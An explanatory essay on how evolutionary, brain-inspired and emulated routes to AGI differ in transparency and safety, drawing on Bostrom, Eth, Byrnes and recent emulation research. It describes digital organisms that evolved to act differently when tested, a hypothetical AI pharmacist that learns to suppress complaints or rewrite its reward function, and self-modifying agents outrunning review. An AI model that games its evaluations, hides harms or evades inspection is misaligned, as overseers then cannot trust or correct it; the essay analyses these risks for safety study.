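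How far the worry applies depends on the kind of selection, and Lehman and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In most engineering work, people write a fitness function, a formula that scores candidates, much as a horse breeder selects for speed. In some scientific experiments, digital organisms compete for memory or processor time without such a formula. Chalmers's description fits these experiments much better than it fits the engineering work. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to arguments of this type, compares the evolution of AI to domestication. If people do the selecting, they can select for traits such as docility and obedience, so it is unclear that drives for dominance or self-preservation would evolve.

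Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, found it difficult to do something like domesticate them. His organisms were small programs that copied themselves, and they could copy faster if they performed certain tasks. For one experiment, he wanted to stop the copying rate from improving, so whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again.

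Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test recorded them as harmless. He changed the inputs to match the random ones in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the helpful tasks only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

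Mutation produced some organisms that happened to behave differently in the test, and the test removed the rest. None of them was aware of being tested. Breeders can therefore domesticate an evolved system only as far as they can measure the trait they want, and Ofria was measuring a trait much simpler than obedience.

### Is evolution itself to blame?

Evolution strategies can evolve the weights of a neural network instead of training them by gradient descent. They make copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, score the copies and move the weights towards those of the better ones.

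The earlier unit with two weights shows how little this changes for an inspector. One step of gradient descent cut its error from 1 to 0.25. Suppose the computer instead starts from the same weights and tries three random changes. Weights of 0.6 and 0.15 give an error of 1.21, weights of 0.4 and 0.45 give 0.49, and weights of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.25. It keeps the last pair. An inspector who receives only the final weights has two numbers to interpret in either case, and in a large network she has billions. Evolution has not made the network harder to read than gradient descent would have, or any easier. (Some writers think that gradient descent itself resembles evolution, which is a separate dispute.)

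Evolving other materials can produce much more readable results. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves computer code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it has two main components. A large language model "mutates" some of the better programs in the population by writing new versions, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to find new mathematical constructions and to establish new limits on how closely any efficient method can approximate solutions to problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

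A program from AlphaEvolve can be read much like a colleague's code. Being written in code cannot fully explain this, because the programs that Mitchell found so hard to understand were also code. Another difference is that older genetic programming swapped and altered pieces at random, while AlphaEvolve uses a language model that has learned from code people wrote, so its changes tend to look like ones a programmer might make. The search also usually begins from a simple program that the user supplies.

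The scoring still doesn't reward clarity unless the user asks for it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can use program length and code complexity to keep its population diverse, which preserves long and complicated programs alongside short ones.

AlphaEvolve has done less to address the second complaint. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts worked hard over many months to discover the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw early results. AlphaEvolve's makers responded by building an interactive tool for setting up and monitoring experiments. Readable code also helps, since an expert can see how a high-scoring program gets its score, but she still has to recognise when the method is wrong.

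Some recent systems evolve the code that controls an AI agent. They are based on the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues cited it as a toy example of a system that might keep stable goals while modifying itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) drops the proof requirement. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects some as parents, has each one modify its own code, and tests whether the new agents work. Replacing proof with trial and selection made a self-improving machine from the designed tradition practical. People can still read its code, but there is no longer a guarantee that each change is an improvement.

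Newer versions make more of the process open to change. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. This brings back selection for successful descendants, although success still means doing well on tests that people chose. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem, so a review of its code may be out of date within hours. MIRI's survey had quoted a 2002 warning about this kind of use from Fleming and Purshouse, who thought evolutionary algorithms looked unsuitable for safety-critical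 work because, being partly random, they cannot guarantee good enough results while a system is running.

All of these agents rely on a language model for most of their thinking. Their evolved code determines which tools the model can use, what information it receives and what happens to its answers. The inspector can learn a good deal about what the agent can do by reading that code. To find out why it chose a particular action, she would also have to understand the model, which was trained by gradient descent.

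## Why did brain-inspired AI come last in Bostrom's ranking?

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI came last because it seemed to combine the main weaknesses of emulation and synthetic AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expected its builders to copy parts of the brain without fully understanding them, as the builders of an emulation would, which would make it less transparent. He also expected it to lack human motives, as synthetic AI would, but this weakness concerns values rather than transparency.

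### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom was more tentative than this ranking suggests. He called neuromorphic AI the "worst outcome" only in a hypothetical example about how research on one technology can produce another. His own view, given a few pages later, was only that neuromorphic designs seem less safe "in expectation", or roughly on average. He accepted that some synthetic designs are less safe than some neuromorphic ones, and he left open whether it would be safer to develop emulation or synthetic AI first.

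Bostrom's main reason was that "imitation can substitute for understanding". People who build a system from the ground up usually need a reasonably good idea of how it will work, while people who copy features of an existing system may not. Suppose the builders of the brain-inspired pharmacist copy a brain circuit that stores a new memory after a single experience, so the machine can learn about a drug from one leaflet. The builders know that the circuit works, but they can't tell the inspector where it keeps what it has learned or what will happen when it fills up.

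The builders of an emulation would copy far more of the brain than the builders of neuromorphic AI, and they might not understand it any better. But Bostrom saw two possible advantages in emulation. The emulation might inherit the motives of the person whose brain they copied, and its owners could use their experience of people to guess what it would be good and bad at. Neuromorphic AI would not have human motives by default, and its strengths and weaknesses might be unfamiliar too.

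Transparency therefore explains only why neuromorphic AI ranks below synthetic AI. Neither would have human motives by default. The case for ranking neuromorphic AI below emulation rests on motives and on people's familiarity with other people. If the ranking were based only on how well the builders understand the inner workings, emulation would probably come last.

The point about motives is also partly true by definition. In an endnote, Bostrom suggested that to count as an emulation, a machine might have to reproduce the values, or the full range of mental tendencies, of a particular person or a typical human being. By that test, a brain-inspired machine that acquired human values might count as an emulation, and only those without human values would still be classed as neuromorphic AI.

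The point about understanding has a different weakness. It works best if the builders of neuromorphic AI are less careful than the builders of synthetic AI. Bostrom's list of things that AI researchers might learn from the brain includes how it represents concepts and how it stores structured information in memory. Builders who borrowed these methods would understand a good deal about their machine and could tell an inspector where to look. People can also build synthetic AI with little understanding, and Bostrom himself noted that faster computers might encourage brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms.

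### Eth's J-shaped curve

Daniel Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, turned the ranking into a graph in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), plotting the expected safety of each kind of AGI against its similarity to a human brain. Synthetic AI is the least similar and emulation the most, with neuromorphic AI in between. He thought a simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular one, would fall between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

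Two dotted lines show the effects he had in mind. One slopes steadily downwards, because he expected a more brainlike AGI to be "messier" and so harder to align with the values its builders chose. The other curves upwards, because an AGI especially similar to a brain would already contain human values. Together they produce a solid J-shaped line, which dips in the middle and ends higher than it began.

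The graph is a sketch, with no data behind it. Some invented numbers show how the two effects add up:

| | Synthetic AI | Neuromorphic AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety from being tidy | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety from human values | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The dip depends on both rows. If AI gained human values steadily as it became more similar to the human brain, neuromorphic AI, halfway along, would get 3 points for values instead of none. Its total would rise to 6 and the dip would disappear. If it got no points for values but were as tidy as synthetic AI, its total would be 5 and the two routes would tie.

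The first row comes closest to measuring transparency, and emulation scores lowest in it. This matches Eth's view that emulation is "perhaps even messier" than neuromorphic AI. He still preferred emulation to synthetic AI, partly because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people.

Messiness probably does not increase steadily with similarity to the brain. A machine can resemble a brain in its wiring, in how it learns, or in having few neurons active at any moment, and these features need not make it equally hard to understand. Having few active neurons might even make it easier. Synthetic AI also varies widely. Eth described it as the work of programmers who conceive of intelligent algorithms, but he also noted that researchers often think of it as an extension of machine learning. Thompson's evolved circuit was nothing like a brain, yet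 it was much harder to understand than the circuits engineers design. How people make a system probably affects how transparent it is at least as much as its resemblance to a brain does.

The other assumption is that an AI would have human values only if it copied a brain almost completely. Bostrom gave this some support when he warned that capturing a person's values might require a very accurate emulation. Eth worried less about small errors, since the brain tolerates small disturbances. Both treated values as spread through the whole brain. If values come mainly from a small part of it, builders might be able to copy that part and leave out most of the rest.

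### A readable part and an unreadable part

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks human values do start in a small part of the brain. He gives the most detailed modern account of this route in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he revised in January 2026, and in two 2025 essays. By "brain-like AGI" he means a machine that learns and plans using the same basic methods as the brain. It need not copy any particular brain or have human drives.

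The largest part of the system would learn from experience. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Dozens of theories about what the layers do contradict one another, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. Nobody can build this part yet, so Byrnes's account of it remains a theory.

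A smaller part supplies the drives. In people, this is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In a brain-like AGI, a reward function would take its place. This is code that scores what happens so that the machine learns to seek higher scores. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects programmers to write this code by hand and thinks a good version would be legible. He estimates that the human genome builds in compassion and a liking for social norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code.

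If he is right, an AI could have human values long before anyone can copy a complete brain, and Eth's rising curve is in the wrong place. But nobody knows what the lines of code are. Byrnes expects the source code of a future AGI to have an empty space marked "reward function", and says nobody knows how to fill it safely.

Suppose the builders of the brain-inspired pharmacist fill it with two rules:

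- Add 1 point for every order the pharmacist dispenses.
- Subtract 1,000 points for every harm that a patient reports.

The inspector can read both rules and see what is wrong with them. The pharmacist loses nothing when a harmed patient keeps quiet, so it may learn to discourage complaints. Byrnes thinks this problem is common when a reward depends on how a machine's behaviour looks from outside, because the machine can learn from the same score either to avoid doing harm or to avoid getting caught.

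An inspector who has read the two rules knows what shapes the AI pharmacist's goals, but knows less about what it wants now. The pharmacist judges a plan by a learned estimate of how rewarding it would be, not by running the reward code on events that haven't happened yet. That estimate belongs to the large part of the system that the inspector cannot easily read. Experience usually brings the estimate closer to the code, but the two may differ in a new situation. If the pharmacist overestimates the reward for a harmless plan, it will learn from the lower reward it receives, but if the plan is to rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

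The learned part would also keep changing after the AI is released. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to alter its own weights as it works things out, so even one with good intentions today would become a different AGI over time. This makes occasional checks less useful. If the machine has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor who examines one decision in a thousand does not know what the machine learned in that time, and may have to redo most of the project to judge that one decision.

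### Brain-like AGI and language models

Byrnes considers brain-like AGI much more dangerous than the language models of 2025, mainly because of where each gets its motives. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote and then produces text by the same process, so it picks up human habits directly, including decent ones. He argues that brains do nothing like this, since a person who watches someone act does not automatically do the same.

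Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join unless the observer already wants some. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would learn about kindness in the same way. It would find out when people are kind and what they get for it, but wouldn't value kindness unless its reward function made kindness rewarding.

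Byrnes illustrates how much language models depend on imitation with guessed figures for a model's chance of finding a difficult proof. Before training, the chance is 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. Learning from human text raises it to 0.1%, training on ratings of the model's answers raises it to 1%, and practice on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. By these figures, imitation multiplies the chance by 10<sup>47</sup> and the later training multiplies it by only 300.

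In 2025 Byrnes also predicted that language models would never become superintelligent, though he acknowledged he could be wrong. In the same essay he mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might stay unsolved however much money people spent on it. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude in 2026, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, shows that these models can contribute to work that no person had done before, though it does not refute his prediction.

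This does not weaken Byrnes's safety argument. He said that if language models came to learn more from practice with rewards and less from imitation, people should worry more about the models deceiving them. He also did not recommend language models as a safe alternative to brain-like AGI, because he thought that turning them into AGI would probably mean removing the features that had made them fairly safe.

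Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*. He accepted that one kind of system could be much harder to align than the other, but thought that interpretability and several other safety methods could transfer between them. He also expected that anyone who built the kind of system Byrnes described would probably use a language model as a component. If so, the learned part of a brain-like AGI might be about as readable as a language model.

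Byrnes and Bostrom both consider this route dangerous, and both point out that the AI would lack human motives by default. But Byrnes is more hopeful about how much the builders would understand. He expects them to write one crucial piece themselves, whereas Bostrom imagined them assembling pieces of biology they could not explain.

### The Dragon Hatchling

Some researchers argue that copying the brain can also make the learned part easier to read. Byrnes had warned that people who develop alternatives to language models often present them, sincerely but mistakenly, as safer, and sometimes as more interpretable. Such claims need separate evidence, and three months later Pathway, a company in Palo Alto, provided some for a language model with a brain-inspired design. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Dragon Hatchling* that they had designed it for interpretability.

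The model is a network of artificial neurons joined by synapses. It uses an old idea from neuroscience, that a synapse grows stronger when activity in one neuron leads another to fire. The increase is the product of the two neurons' activities. If the first neuron's activity is 0.5 and the second's is 0.4, the synapse gains 0.2, and if either neuron is inactive, it gains nothing. These changes serve as the model's working memory while it reads.

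At any moment, only about 5% of the values were above zero in one of the two sets of neuron activities that control the synapses. Most synapses were therefore not strengthening, which makes it easier to see what the others respond to. The researchers did not train the model to keep so few values above zero, and attribute this mainly to its design.

Kosowski and colleagues trained a version that runs efficiently on ordinary AI chips. It is a gradient-trained network, and whether such networks count as brain-inspired is a separate dispute. It stores its memory in a compressed form, which the researchers used to calculate the strength of each synapse. They tested it with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), far fewer than the leading models of 2026 have. At those sizes, it performed about as well on language and translation as networks of the same size built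 like GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

Kosowski and colleagues looked for readable synapses in a model trained on translated European Parliament debates. They searched for synapses whose strength separated sentences about a concept from other sentences, and found one for currencies and one for countries. The currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" and its French equivalent, "livre sterling".

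They then had ChatGPT write 50 new sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies. Across all 2,500 pairings of a currency sentence with a politics sentence, the currency sentence produced the stronger synapse about 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that the synapse tracks the topic in sentences outside the model's training data.

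The test is weaker evidence that the brain-inspired design makes a model easier to read. It compared two sets of sentences rather than two designs, so it doesn't show that a similar search would fail in an ordinary language model. The researchers report only a few such synapses, which they found by looking for them, and the rest may be much less clear. The test also doesn't show that the model uses the currency synapse when it translates. To find out, someone would have to change the synapse's strength and see whether the translation changed.

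Kosowski and colleagues got mixed results when they tried joining two models. They trained a small model to translate between English and Spanish, then made two copies and trained one further on French and the other on Portuguese. They joined the copies by placing their neurons side by side and averaging the remaining parameters. If the concepts in each copy were cleanly separated, the combined model should have kept the abilities of both. It could still translate all three languages into English, but when translating from English it mixed Spanish, French and Portuguese in the same sentence. A little more training fixed this.

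The researchers also studied the permanent connections of a version with 24 million parameters. One of its four groups of connections seemed to work mainly by suppressing activity, but the researchers didn't discuss it because they had no convincing way to isolate negative signals. Such connections could matter a great deal to a safety inspector, who often wants to know what stops a machine from doing something.

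Kosowski and colleagues hope eventually to predict how a large model will behave over a long period from short tests on smaller ones, which they recognise is more ambitious than explaining what a model is doing now. Their readability tests covered topics such as currencies, not aims. To learn whether the design would help an inspector identify an AGI's goals, researchers would need to test a version that pursues its own goals over long periods.

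Even if a brain-like AGI were easier to read than a language model, that might not help much. Byrnes called the question a red herring in the 2026 revision of his series. He thought people might be able to understand any single item in the AGI's learned knowledge, given enough time, but there would be millions of items and they would keep changing. A company that kept pausing its AGI to study them could also lose to a competitor that ran its own at full speed.

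## Would an emulated human brain be easier or harder to understand?

An emulated human brain would probably be easier to predict than an unfamiliar AI, at least at first, but its inner workings would probably be harder to understand. People have long experience of how other people behave, and much of it should apply to an accurate copy of a person. But they couldn't learn how the copy works from that experience, and its builders might not know either.

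### Copying a brain without explaining it

Bostrom divided building an emulation into three stages: scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model of its neurons, and running the model. To do the translation, the builders need to know a lot about neurons, but they don't need a theory of memory or judgement.

One common model of a neuron is simple enough to work through by hand. Signals from other neurons raise or lower its voltage, which also leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a signal to the neurons it connects to, and its voltage drops back to zero. Suppose a neuron keeps 90% of its voltage from one moment to the next and fires at 10:

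new voltage = (0.9 × old voltage) + incoming signals

If a signal of 4 arrives at each of three moments, the voltage rises from 0 to 4, then 7.6, then 10.84, so the neuron fires. If another neuron also sends an inhibitory signal of −4 at the third moment, the voltage reaches only 6.84 and the neuron does not fire.

To emulate the pharmacist, a computer would apply rules like this one, though probably more complicated, to billions of neurons. No line of the program would mention warfarin. Her knowledge of it would depend on which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and the builders would have copied those connections without knowing which ones mattered.

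How much theory the builders need depends partly on their equipment. As an extreme case, Bostrom imagined emulating a brain particle by particle from the laws of quantum mechanics, which would require no knowledge of biology but an impossible amount of computing. Builders with weaker scanners and computers have to leave details out, so they have to know which details matter. They might therefore understand their emulation better than builders with more powerful equipment would.

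Bostrom also described how an emulation could start working quite suddenly. Suppose the scans and computers are ready, but mistakes in the neuron models make the emulation behave like a brain having a seizure. When the builders fix the last mistake, it might become a coherent mind, and they would have a human emulation without having spent years learning from working emulations of smaller animals.

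### Familiar flaws

Chalmers argued for familiarity when he compared the values of different kinds of AI. He expected "human-based AI", meaning emulations and enhanced humans, to inherit human flaws, but thought these were "imperfections that we understand well". He was referring to what people know about one another without studying the brain. A hospital manager with no knowledge of neuroscience knows that tired pharmacists make more mistakes and that some hide them.

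He also saw where this knowledge might stop applying. An emulation that values its own survival might come to care more about other emulations than about biological people. Emulations would differ even more from biological people if designers made many copies of one person or adjusted the copies' values afterwards. Copies of one person would presumably all overlook the same things, and no manager has experience with a staff like that.

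Our familiarity with human minds helps us understand an emulation only if the copy is accurate. Bostrom distinguished a high-fidelity emulation, which keeps the person's knowledge, skills and values, from a distorted one, which can do most of the same intellectual work but has some dispositions that are not human. He also described a generic emulation, which would start out rather like an infant. He thought the first emulations would probably fall short of high fidelity. A distorted copy of a pharmacist, for example, could be harder to judge than an obviously alien machine, because her voice and manner would encourage former colleagues to assume that the rest of her had been copied accurately too.

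Conversation is a weak test of an emulation's accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A questioner who didn't know the answer could mistake the model's invention for a real memory. The field still has no standard way to check that a brain model is faithful.

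### Bostrom's comparison with AI

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulation over AI: that people would understand its performance better, that it would inherit human motives, and that the rise to superhuman ability would be slower. Only the first concerns transparency, and he found it plausible because people had plenty of experience with the strengths and weaknesses of human intelligence but none with human-level AI.

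But Bostrom limited the claim to a "snapshot" of a mind. Knowing what a digitised person can and cannot do is different from knowing how she will respond to changes meant to improve her performance. He thought careful programmers might be able to build an AI that people could understand both as it is now and as it changes.

He thought an emulation might be more predictable than a generic AI at a similar stage of development. He was unsure whether an emulation would still be more predictable, once enhanced, than an AI engineered by competent programmers who cared about safety. That doubt depends on someone being able to build such an AI.

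If the owners of the emulated pharmacist added neurons to improve her memory, as in the earlier example, she might remember every prescription she has ever seen, or she might recall so many similar cases at once that she could no longer decide between them. Nobody who knew the original woman could predict which would happen. The programmers of the hand-written pharmacist could add a rule and check their proof again, although that can take a lot of work, as it did for the seL4 kernel.

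Even an unmodified emulation could be hard to predict in a new situation. Bostrom, writing about motives, thought it might be hard to predict how even a person chosen for exceptional virtue would act in radically alien circumstances, with superhuman intelligence and a chance of ruling the world. A pharmacist's colleagues, for example, know her from years of ordinary working days, which may not show how her emulation would act in such circumstances.

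### Experiments on a stored mind

In a footnote to MIRI's survey, Muehlhauser called emulations mostly black boxes, but added that people could search every bit of one with database tools. Searching might not help much. An inspector who searched an emulated pharmacist's files for "warfarin" would find nothing, because the word isn't stored there as text.

Muehlhauser's hope that a working emulation would speed up neuroscience is more plausible, because researchers could do experiments on an emulation that nobody can do on a living person. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, describes this as combining the control of a computer model with the detail of biology. The inspector could save the pharmacist's state, ask whether to dispense aspirin, and record the answer. She could then restore the saved state, silence some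 neurons and ask again. Any difference in the answer would come from silencing those neurons, or from chance if the model includes random events.

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so silencing each one in turn for a one-second test would take about 2,700 years. A thousand copies of the emulation working in parallel could finish in under three years, but testing neurons one at a time would miss those that matter only in combination. Thompson's automatic test missed such cells in an evolved circuit of 100 cells.

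In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this kind of experiment on something people already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. They had a complete map of its roughly 3,500 transistors and could record what each one did. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

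When they disabled one transistor at a time, they found some that stopped only one of the games from starting. These transistors did general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and happened to be essential for only that game. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might wrongly conclude that these were "Donkey Kong transistors". The other methods also found patterns in the data, but none recovered the chip's known organisation.

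The methods that failed on the chip might work better on animals, since a chip differs from a brain and three games are a narrow range of behaviour. But the result is still a serious problem for anyone who expects access to a system to lead quickly to understanding it. Jonas and Kording had better access to their chip than any neuroscientist has to a brain, and they could repeat every experiment exactly. The result is weaker evidence against Muehlhauser's longer-term hope, since researchers with a working emulation could also invent better methods and test them on it.

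### The worm: a map with signals missing

In 1986, after some 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a wiring map of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which link neurons electrically. Forty years later, no model reproduces everything the worm can do.

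The map of the worm's brain leaves out much of what the neurons do. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than the map suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses. The worm makes more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, a family of signalling molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounts for them. So although people sometimes cite the worm as proof that a complete map of a brain doesn't explain it, the worm is a better example of incomplete access than of complete access without understanding.

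The wiring also varies between worms, and as many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex. Builders emulating a particular individual therefore can't assume that details missing from one brain will match those in another. Nobody yet knows how much the differences affect behaviour.

BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, shows how far researchers have come. It contains detailed models of 136 neurons and controls a digital body with 96 muscles, which moves in a zigzag like a real worm following a chemical trail. Researchers checked the neuron models against electrical recordings for only five representative neurons and estimated the rest from groups of similar cells. The model also allows experiments that would be difficult in an animal. Removing the synapses and gap junctions, for example, disrupted activity across the network and made the digital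 worm move forward less well. The model does not yet reproduce any behaviour other than the zigzag movement.

Researchers can also predict the worm's neural activity without using its wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and their best networks predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks might become very good at prediction while explaining little about how the worm works.

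### The fly: good predictions from a simple rule

The best evidence for emulation so far comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 FlyWire, a large collaboration, published a wiring diagram of a whole adult female brain, with 139,255 neurons and 50 million connections, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The fly is a much more demanding test than the worm. Flies can walk, fly, navigate over distances and form long-term memories, as the FlyWire paper *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* notes.

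Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the report with Zanichelli, used the diagram with colleagues to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each one followed a leaky rule like the one in the earlier example. The strength of the connection between two neurons came from a simple formula:

connection strength = sign × number of synapses × *w*

The sign was positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. The researchers inferred which it does from predictions about the chemical it releases. *w* was the same everywhere and was the only number they had to fit. They stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second and adjusted *w* until a neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

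They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that about 91% of the 164 predictions were correct. For example, the model predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons would inhibit feeding, and experiments supported this. The researchers also silenced neurons in the model to find out which ones a behaviour depended on, then silenced the same neurons in flies.

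These results support the idea behind emulation, because the researchers did not have to write any rules for feeding. They also support Muehlhauser's expectation that a working model would help neuroscience. A companion study used the same model to identify different circuits that make a walking fly stop in different situations.

But the 91% figure covers only a small part of what a fly does. Most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming of the antennae, which researchers had already studied closely, and the team had set *w* using the feeding circuit itself. Neurons in the model stay silent until something stimulates them, whereas many in a living brain fire spontaneously. The model also leaves out gap junctions and most effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. It has no equivalent of hunger, which often makes flies choose cooler places than they would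 when well fed.

Measuring how strongly real neurons affect one another would help. With about 140,000 neurons, there are nearly 20 billion possible influences of one neuron on another, far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues pointed out that only about 0.01% of pairs have a synapse between them. If neurons without a synapse have little direct effect on each other, around 2 million influences remain to be measured. The worm's chemical signals suggest that this assumption will sometimes be wrong.

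### Values that nobody copied

When researchers can't measure a value, they may have a computer learn it. Lappalainen and colleagues did this for a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from wiring maps but set other values, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds, by training the model to estimate motion in film clips. The trained neurons reproduced several known properties of real ones, including stronger responses to movement in particular directions. The results depended heavily on correct wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

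This method makes models more accurate, but it weakens the claim that an emulation is simply a copy. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that more than one set of model values can often fit the same recordings of activity. The two-weight unit described earlier has the same problem, since different weights can pass the same test. If builders fitted the pharmacist's unmeasured values this way, her emulation could match every recording of her brain and still behave differently from her in a situation no recording covered.

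Fitting some of the emulation's parameter values, instead of copying them all from the original woman's brain, would weaken the argument from familiarity more than the argument from opacity. An inspector would understand neither the fitted values nor the copied ones. But the inspector could no longer assume that the emulation would react as the woman would have, because some of the values that determine its reactions didn't come from her.

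### The mouse: a grain of cortex

A mouse brain has around 70 million neurons, and researchers have mapped only small pieces of it in detail. The largest is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand, and the MICrONS consortium published the map in 2025. The piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software detected. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand.

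The MICrONS researchers also spent nearly 20 hours over six days recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. This lets them compare what a neuron did with how it was connected. Zanichelli and colleagues call this combination of activity and wiring data exceptionally rare.

The recordings cover excitatory neurons but not the inhibitory ones that restrain them, and they sampled each neuron only six to ten times a second, too slowly to time individual signals. The mapped volume is about 0.2% of the brain, so many of its connections come from neurons outside it. Researchers can use the data to test ideas about how structure relates to activity, but they still cannot reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure alone.

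The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to build a digital simulation of a rodent brain. Related goals became part of the EU's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with about €1 billion to spend over a decade. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

### Brain emulation in 2026

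Nobody has fully emulated a brain, not even a worm's. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten features and found none that scored highly on all of them. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, either. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, and most recordings last only minutes or hours.

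The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers identified about 16,000 cells in it but fully checked only 104 neurons. The Allen Institute report *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

Brain mapping is getting cheaper quickly. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*. Better AI has since reduced the need for corrections so much that, in cubic-millimetre samples, they cost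 about as much as the images.

Natural movement is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate, since the digital fly moved naturally even when steered by a worm's wiring. Better tests would check whether a model also matches the animal's neural activity and responds as the animal does when researchers silence particular neurons.

Data from a young zebrafish may soon provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers have recorded the activity of about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. In 2025, they expected to finish a wiring map of the same fish within about a year. They could then test whether knowing the wiring improves predictions of its neurons' future activity.

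Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to keep improving faster than recordings of their activity, because a preserved brain, unlike a living one, can be photographed slowly. Anyone who emulates a person may therefore have a detailed map but very few recordings of individual neurons. The researchers propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity, then applying those rules to larger brains. This would require much more knowledge of neurons than anyone has now, and it still might not explain how a pharmacist, for example, decides to withhold aspirin.

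## Did the rankings give good advice about which route to speed up?

The rankings were not a very reliable guide to which route to speed up, because they compared finished minds, while funders can only pay for research. Research aimed at one kind of mind may produce another kind first. Even if it produces the intended kind, people may go on to build a more dangerous one. At a 2009 workshop, most participants thought emulation would be the safest route to AGI, but two years later a similar group advised against speeding it up.

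### Aiming for emulation and getting something else

Bostrom wanted policymakers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce danger, a principle he called differential technological development. The principle is hard to apply when work on one technology tends to bring about another, which he called a technology coupling. His main example was emulation. Even if emulation is the safest route, followed by synthetic AI and then neuromorphic AI, people who push for it might get neuromorphic AI instead. They might have got a safer result by aiming for synthetic AI.

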